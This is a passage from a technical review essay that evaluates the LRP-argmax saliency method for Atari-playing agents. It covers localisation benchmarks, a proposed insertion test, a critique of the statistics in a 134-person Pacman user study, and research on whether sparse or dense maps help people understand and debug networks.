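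The scoring rules affect the results at least as much as the methods do. In Biparva and Tsotsos's comparison, Excitation Backprop got 38.7% of the boxes wrong on GoogLeNet. In Mopuri and colleagues' comparison, its contrastive version has an error rate of 69.25% on the same network and photographs. Mopuri and colleagues also count every misclassified photograph as an error, which presumably explains part of the gap. That rule affects all methods on an unmodified network equally, so comparisons within a row remain fair, but error rates from different papers shouldn't be ranked together.

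Two smaller tests gave mixed results. In the first, Mopuri and colleagues adapted VGG-16 to recognise bikes, cars and people, and measured how precisely each map covered the object's pixels in 150 test images per class. CNN Fixations had an average precision of 64.9%, compared with 60.1% for Grad-CAM and 50.9% for contrastive Excitation Backprop. In the second, each method produced a single box for objects of classes the network had not been trained on. CNN Fixations and plain gradients tied, with a recall of 0.32 and a precision of 0.36.

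Before the pixel test, Mopuri and colleagues blurred the points into a continuous map and used the training images to choose the best cut-off for each method. They therefore scored a smooth region built from sparse points. This is a reasonable way to find objects, but a viewer of an LRP-argmax map sees the sparse points without the blurring.

Another reason the results transfer poorly to LRP-argmax is that it follows winners to new positions and adds up relevance where paths meet, while CNN Fixations did neither in the convolutional layers of these networks. The results show that a sparse trace through a classifier can locate objects about as well as good dense methods, but they offer little evidence on whether the pixels an LRP-argmax map highlights account for an agent's decision.

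### The missing insertion test

An insertion test would address that question directly, but Huber's chapter on LRP-argmax gives no insertion or deletion score for the method, and the Atari benchmark covers only methods that alter the screen. The benchmark could still serve as a template for such a test. It uses four games and two kinds of fill, and it scores the Q-value and the advantage separately.

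Its results also show why the advantage score matters. With random fill, random maps had advantage scores of 0.40 in Frostbite and 0.89 in Space Invaders, higher than all the methods in the main comparison. Other versions of two methods did better, but only after Huber and colleagues changed how those methods altered the screen. No method did well on all four combinations of fill and output. If LRP-argmax separates actions as poorly as the randomisation check suggests, it may do well on Q-values and no better than chance on advantages, a difference that an average of the two scores would hide.

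The experiment should change one part of the method at a time. The last step, from the first convolutional layer to the pixels, can stay the same throughout.

| Rule in the fully connected layers | Rule in the two middle steps | Question it helps to answer |
|---|---|---|
| z+ | winner-take-all | How well does the published method do? |
| z+ | z+ | What does following winners change? |
| signed | winner-take-all | Does negative relevance help to separate actions? |
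| signed | z+ | Does that help depend on following winners? |
| z+ | one positive contributor, drawn at random | Does it matter that the recipient is the winner? |

The last row is a control for sparsity. Here too, each unit passes all its relevance to one contributor, but the contributor is chosen at random, so the map still conserves the Q-value and looks sparse. If the random map scored as well as LRP-argmax, the benefit would come from concentrating relevance in few places, not from the choice of places. A single random draw could score well by chance, so the test should repeat the draw several times per screen.

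The test should also compare each sparse map with the full z+ map and with the same number of the brightest z+ pixels. It should compute the map for a second action on each screen too, which neither the randomisation check nor the benchmark did. If a method is good, an action's map should raise that action's advantage faster than another action's map does.

A thousand screens per game would probably be enough to detect moderate differences. In the benchmark, the scores for a single method often had a standard deviation of around 3 between screens. If the screens were independent, the average of 1,000 would have a standard error of about 0.1. Consecutive screens from one game are very similar, so the real uncertainty is larger, and spreading the sample over many games would be better. Comparing the rules screen by screen would also help, because an unusually easy or difficult screen affects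 the scores of all the rules.

The test would need less preparation than the original benchmark because none of the five rules in the table has a setting to tune. Huber and colleagues tried 4,918 combinations of settings for their methods.

Anyone testing LRP-argmax should take the rule from the original paper or its code. LRP-argmax selects a winner for every unit that holds relevance by comparing contributions, which depend on the weights as well as the activations. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) instead describes the method as selecting only the neuron with the highest activation in each convolutional layer. That version would send all the relevance through three units, one per convolutional layer, and its map could cover no more than a single patch of eight by eight pixels. A low score for that map would not be evidence about LRP-argmax.

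## Do people understand a sparse map better?

Huber and colleagues designed LRP-argmax with beginners in mind, but their 2019 paper includes no test with beginners. Its evidence is one pair of maps each from Enduro, Space Invaders and Pacman. The sparse maps look tidier, but Huber and colleagues picked the screens and interpreted the maps themselves, so these examples can't show what other people would learn from the maps.

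They write that viewers need the detail around the player in the Pacman map to see that the agent will most likely move right. An experimenter could test this by asking people to guess the next move from many such maps and counting the correct guesses. The maps may not help much, because the randomisation check suggested that they hardly differ between actions. If the map for "left" is bright in the same places, a viewer who correctly guesses "right" has probably worked it out from the pellets and ghosts.

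### Drawing conclusions from a dark area

The obstacles in Space Invaders were dark in the agent's saliency maps. Huber and colleagues hypothesized that, if the agent plays well, this suggests good players might not need the obstacles. They also hope to teach human players what agents have learned, but a beginner who believed this hypothesis would stop taking cover behind the obstacles.

The obstacles may have been runners-up at many units. Even if the agent really ignored them, that wouldn't show that the best players should, because an agent can score well without finding every useful trick. Someone who saw only the z+ map, where all the obstacles are bright, would probably have started from the opposite hypothesis.

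Atrey, Clary and Jensen address this kind of reasoning in *Exploratory Not Explanatory* (2020). They reviewed how researchers use saliency maps of game-playing agents and found that the explanations were often subjective and impossible to falsify. They propose treating each reading of a map as a hypothesis, changing the game, and checking whether the agent behaves as the hypothesis predicts. To test whether the obstacles matter, researchers would delete or move them while keeping the aliens and projectiles in place, then compare the agent's Q-values and moves. The test should include screens on which a projectile is about to hit the player, since the obstacles may matter only then.

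### A study with 134 people

In 2020 Huber and colleagues tested LRP-argmax maps on 134 people from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs. All participants played Pacman and had to pass a quiz on its rules. Those who would see saliency maps also took a quiz about them.

The study used three agents. One learned from the normal game score. Another received rewards only for eating power pills, which make the ghosts edible for a while. The third learned from the normal score with an extra penalty whenever a ghost ate it.

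Participants watched a video of each agent, made up of five short clips. The clips were either random or came from HIGHLIGHTS-DIV, an algorithm that selects varied moments when the agent's best action has a much higher Q-value than its second-best. For each type of clip, one group saw plain video and another saw it with the LRP-argmax map overlaid in green, making four groups.

In one task, participants described each agent's strategy in writing and selected up to three objects that mattered most to it. Correct objects raised their score and wrong ones lowered it. In the other task, they compared the agents in pairs and chose which of the two they would want to play on their behalf. The correct choice was the agent with the higher average game score.

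| Group | Average object score | Correct choices between agents |
|---|---|---|
| Random clips | 1.50 | 54% |
| Random clips with maps | 0.73 | 65% |
| HIGHLIGHTS-DIV clips | 2.50 | 70% |
| HIGHLIGHTS-DIV clips with maps | 2.55 | 71% |

Without maps, selecting clips with HIGHLIGHTS-DIV significantly improved both the object score (p = 0.008) and the choice between agents (p = 0.014). Adding maps produced no significant gain on either task and didn't make people more satisfied with the videos.

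Huber and colleagues report two marginal effects. With random clips, people who saw maps chose the better agent more often than people who did not (p = 0.062). With HIGHLIGHTS-DIV clips, they described the agents' strategies better, scoring an average of 2.13, compared with 1.50 without maps (p = 0.088).

The evidence for both effects is weaker than these p-values suggest. The tests appear to be one-sided, meaning they can detect only a benefit from the maps, and two-sided tests would roughly double the p-values. Huber and colleagues also report nine tests of whether the maps helped. If the maps had no effect and the tests were independent, two or more of the nine would have p-values below 0.1 about 23% of the time.

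The maps may also have done some harm. With random clips, the object score was half as high in the group with maps. The reported p-value is 0.965, and in a one-sided test a value so close to 1 means that the difference was in the opposite direction to the one tested for. A test for harm would have given roughly 0.035. Nobody predicted this result, and it did not recur with the HIGHLIGHTS-DIV clips, so it should be treated as cautiously as the hints of benefit.

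Sparse maps may still have a modest benefit, because the study was too small to detect one reliably. After Huber and colleagues excluded people who hadn't watched attentively, each group had just over 30 members. With groups of that size, a comparison has at least an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if the difference is about 0.6 standard deviations or larger.

Participants who saw maps gave better descriptions mainly because they wrote that the agent paid attention to the area around Pacman. Two of the paper's authors had written the answer key before the study, and the paper calls Pacman the agents' main source of information. The sparse maps suggest the same, but the z+ map marks nearly everything in the maze. If the answer key relied on the sparse maps, participants earned points for repeating what the maps showed them, whether or not it was true of the agent.

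### Why the maps helped so little

Most participants in the map groups didn't mention the maps when they justified their answers. Fewer than one in three justifications referred to the green marks in the strategy task, and even fewer did in the comparison task. One participant said the green area "needed to be bigger or more prominent", but the method is meant to mark fewer pixels. Huber and colleagues suspect that video is part of the difficulty, since viewers have to follow the marks and the game at the same time.

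They had also altered the maps to make the videos easier to watch. The agent chooses a new action only every fourth frame, so they showed a new map on that frame and blended it with the previous one on the frames in between, which reduced flicker. They also rescaled the map for each decision so that the brightest pixel always had the same value. This meant that total brightness no longer reflected the Q-value, so the study couldn't test whether conservation helps readers.

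Some people in the pilot studies mistakenly thought an agent was good when its attention was spread over different areas. They inferred that it was considering more information, when it hadn't yet learned what was important. A participant in the main study was unsure whether to prefer an agent that looked around or one that focused on a small area. LRP-argmax may also cause the opposite mistake. It concentrates relevance whatever the agent has learned, so a viewer could take a focused map as a sign of skill.

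None of the four groups saw the dense z+ maps. The study compares sparse maps only with no maps, so its results don't establish whether dense maps would do better or worse.

### Experiments on the amount and grain of highlighting

Mixed results like these are common. *How Explainable AI Affects Human Performance* (Müller, 2024) reviewed 68 studies of saliency maps for still images. Of the 47 that compared maps with no maps, 55% reported better performance with maps, 30% worse performance and 70% no effect. The percentages add up to more than 100 because one study could find different effects in different conditions.

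The review's closest evidence on density is a chess experiment in *Explain Your Move* (2019), in which experienced players chose moves with the help of saliency maps. One kind of map helped them a lot, but two others made them play worse. Müller attributes the worse play to highlighting too few or too many positions. She also cites the experiment as evidence that people may miss an important feature when the map doesn't highlight it. The maps differed in which positions they marked as well as in how many, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of density, but it gives little reason to assume that fewer marks are always better.

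In another study in Müller's review, only the more experienced radiologists diagnosed bone fractures more accurately with fine-grained maps than with coarse ones that marked broad areas. Grain and sparsity are different properties, though, since a fine-grained map can cover the whole image with tiny marks and a coarse one can consist of a single blob.

Huber and colleagues partly overlook this difference when they argue for a sparser map. They cite a finding that traditional saliency maps are too fine-grained for people to detect the relevant features easily. That finding supports drawing larger regions, but LRP-argmax ends with a dense step that adds pixel-level detail. *XRAI* (2019), which builds maps from whole segments of an image, cites a similar report that people understand regions more easily than pixels.

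How fine a saliency map should be may depend on which features the network uses. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) describes a classifier that told leaves apart by their edges or veins. Coarse maps blurred these features, and people seemed to need more time to notice them. Another classifier relied on the background, which a gradient map could break into many small patches, making it hard to tell whether the network used the whole area or some combination of details. LRP-argmax might cause the same confusion if an agent relied on a feature that spans much of the image, such as the course of the road in Enduro.

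*Leveraging Sparse Linear Layers for Debuggable Deep Networks* (2021) reports the largest benefit of sparsity for people. Participants saw the features that an image classifier used in its last layer and had to pick the image that the classifier would score highest for a class. They were right 63% of the time when the layer used few features and 36% of the time when it used many, where chance was 33%.

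This is a big difference in correct prediction, but the researchers had made the classifier's last layer sparse. The participants saw a short list because that layer used few features. A sparse map of an ordinary network, by contrast, omits features that the network still uses. The experiment is therefore a better argument for simplifying networks than for simplifying maps of complicated ones.

For text, *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) measured how much explanations with one, two or three features improve predictions of a language model's answers. More features did not always help, and explanations that pointed to whole sentences worked better than those that pointed to single tokens. This again suggests that the unit matters at least as much as the number. But researchers increasingly use language models in place of human readers in such tests, and *Limitations of Automated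 Simulatability* (2026) warns that these models can predict answers without using the explanation. Their results may therefore not carry over to people.

### Liking a map, using it quickly and getting the answer right

Some researchers treat sparsity as a measure of readability. *Explaining What Machines See* (2025) defines sparsity as the largest value in a map divided by the mean, and states that a high score makes a map easier to understand. On an Atari screen of 7,056 pixels, a map with 42 equally bright pixels and the rest at zero would score 168, while a map with one bright pixel would score 7,056 and so count as far easier to understand.

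*Leveraging Mental Models for Human-Centered Explanations* (2026) reports a study of explanations for an AI that detects fake reviews. Most participants disliked word highlighting, and they suggested making it more selective and less visually noisy. But their main complaint was that the highlights weren't connected to the AI's reasoning. They wanted notes on why the marked words mattered, which removing some of the highlights would not provide.

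A few participants valued highlighting for quick reading, and some evidence suggests that it saves time. In *HoT* (2025), highlights on the relevant facts helped people check a language model's answers faster. The experiment compared highlights with no highlights, so it doesn't show whether fewer highlights would be faster still. The paper also reports accuracy separately for correct and incorrect answers, which matters because people could save time just by agreeing with the model more often.

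In several studies Müller reviewed, saliency maps made people agree with the AI more without making them more accurate. One study in her review suggested that the easiest maps to use may also be the most likely to lead people to repeat the AI's errors. Sparse maps could carry the same risk if they are easier to take in.

Even people's confidence that they understand a saliency map is a poor guide to whether they do. In an experiment in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (2017), 50 people used saliency maps of captioned photographs to judge whether the picture or the caption influenced the network more. They were right 52% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They felt very confident in their wrong answers about as often as in their right ones.

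*MorphoSHAP* (2026) sensibly tests performance and preference separately. In one task, participants try to identify an object from a map and a partly masked image. In another, they choose the clearest and most accurate map. But in the second task they are told to choose maps that aren't "so broad that they became uninformative", so a preference for compact maps may partly reflect the instructions.

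### What makes a selection useful?

The main argument for LRP-argmax was Miller's finding that people explain things by selecting a few causes. The Pacman study supports this finding, but its evidence has little to do with sparse maps. Every video had five clips, so the random and HIGHLIGHTS-DIV versions were equally selective. People learned more from HIGHLIGHTS-DIV because it picked the moments when the choice of action mattered most. This criterion compares an action with its alternative, as Miller's contrastive questions do. LRP-argmax selects by size of contribution, and none of these studies shows that this helps people.

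Other results in Müller's review suggest that people can use more information if someone organises it. Several studies gave participants more than one map per image, such as one for each feature or a tree of maps showing how different areas affected the AI's confidence, and all of these versions led to better performance than a single standard map. Combining a map with information about what the network had recognised in the marked areas also helped. A dense map might therefore fail beginners because it shows many causes in one layer without separating them. If so, grouping the pixels by object could work better than deleting most of them.

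A direct test would show the same clips to four groups, one with no maps, one with z+ maps, one with LRP-argmax maps, and one with z+ maps cut to the same number of pixels as the LRP-argmax maps. Participants could then predict what the agent will do after the game is changed, such as by removing an obstacle. Running the agent would give the correct answer, so nobody would have to write an answer key from the maps. Detecting a difference of 0.3 standard deviations between two groups would take about 175 people in each. The test would also be worth repeating with still images, since video may have hidden an effect in the Pacman study.

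### When a developer is looking for the unexpected

The case for dense maps is strongest when someone is searching for a fault. Müller found that saliency maps helped most consistently in tasks that involved detecting bugs or biases. In interviews, professional developers described using maps to spot unreasonable attention and to form and test hypotheses about what a network relies on. In experiments, maps made people more likely to notice that an AI depended on a misleading cue. However, these studies didn't compare sparse with dense maps.

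A developer doesn't know in advance where the fault is, and it may not involve the input that contributes most. If an agent steered partly by the points display, but other inputs always contributed more, LRP-argmax would leave the display unmarked and a z+ map would mark it faintly. The developer may have to check several harmless marks to find this one, but that is probably better than releasing an agent with a hidden dependence on the score.

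Dense maps don't make such searches reliable, however. In one study that Müller reviewed, maps helped people judge a faulty model when it had learned a spurious correlation, but not when the fault came from wrong labels or reset weights. Developers also sometimes stopped searching once they had found an apparent problem in a few examples. A sparse map could encourage this by marking one obvious candidate, and a dense map could do so by including whatever the developer already suspected. It would be safer to list every object marked across many screens, even faintly, and remove each from the game in turn.
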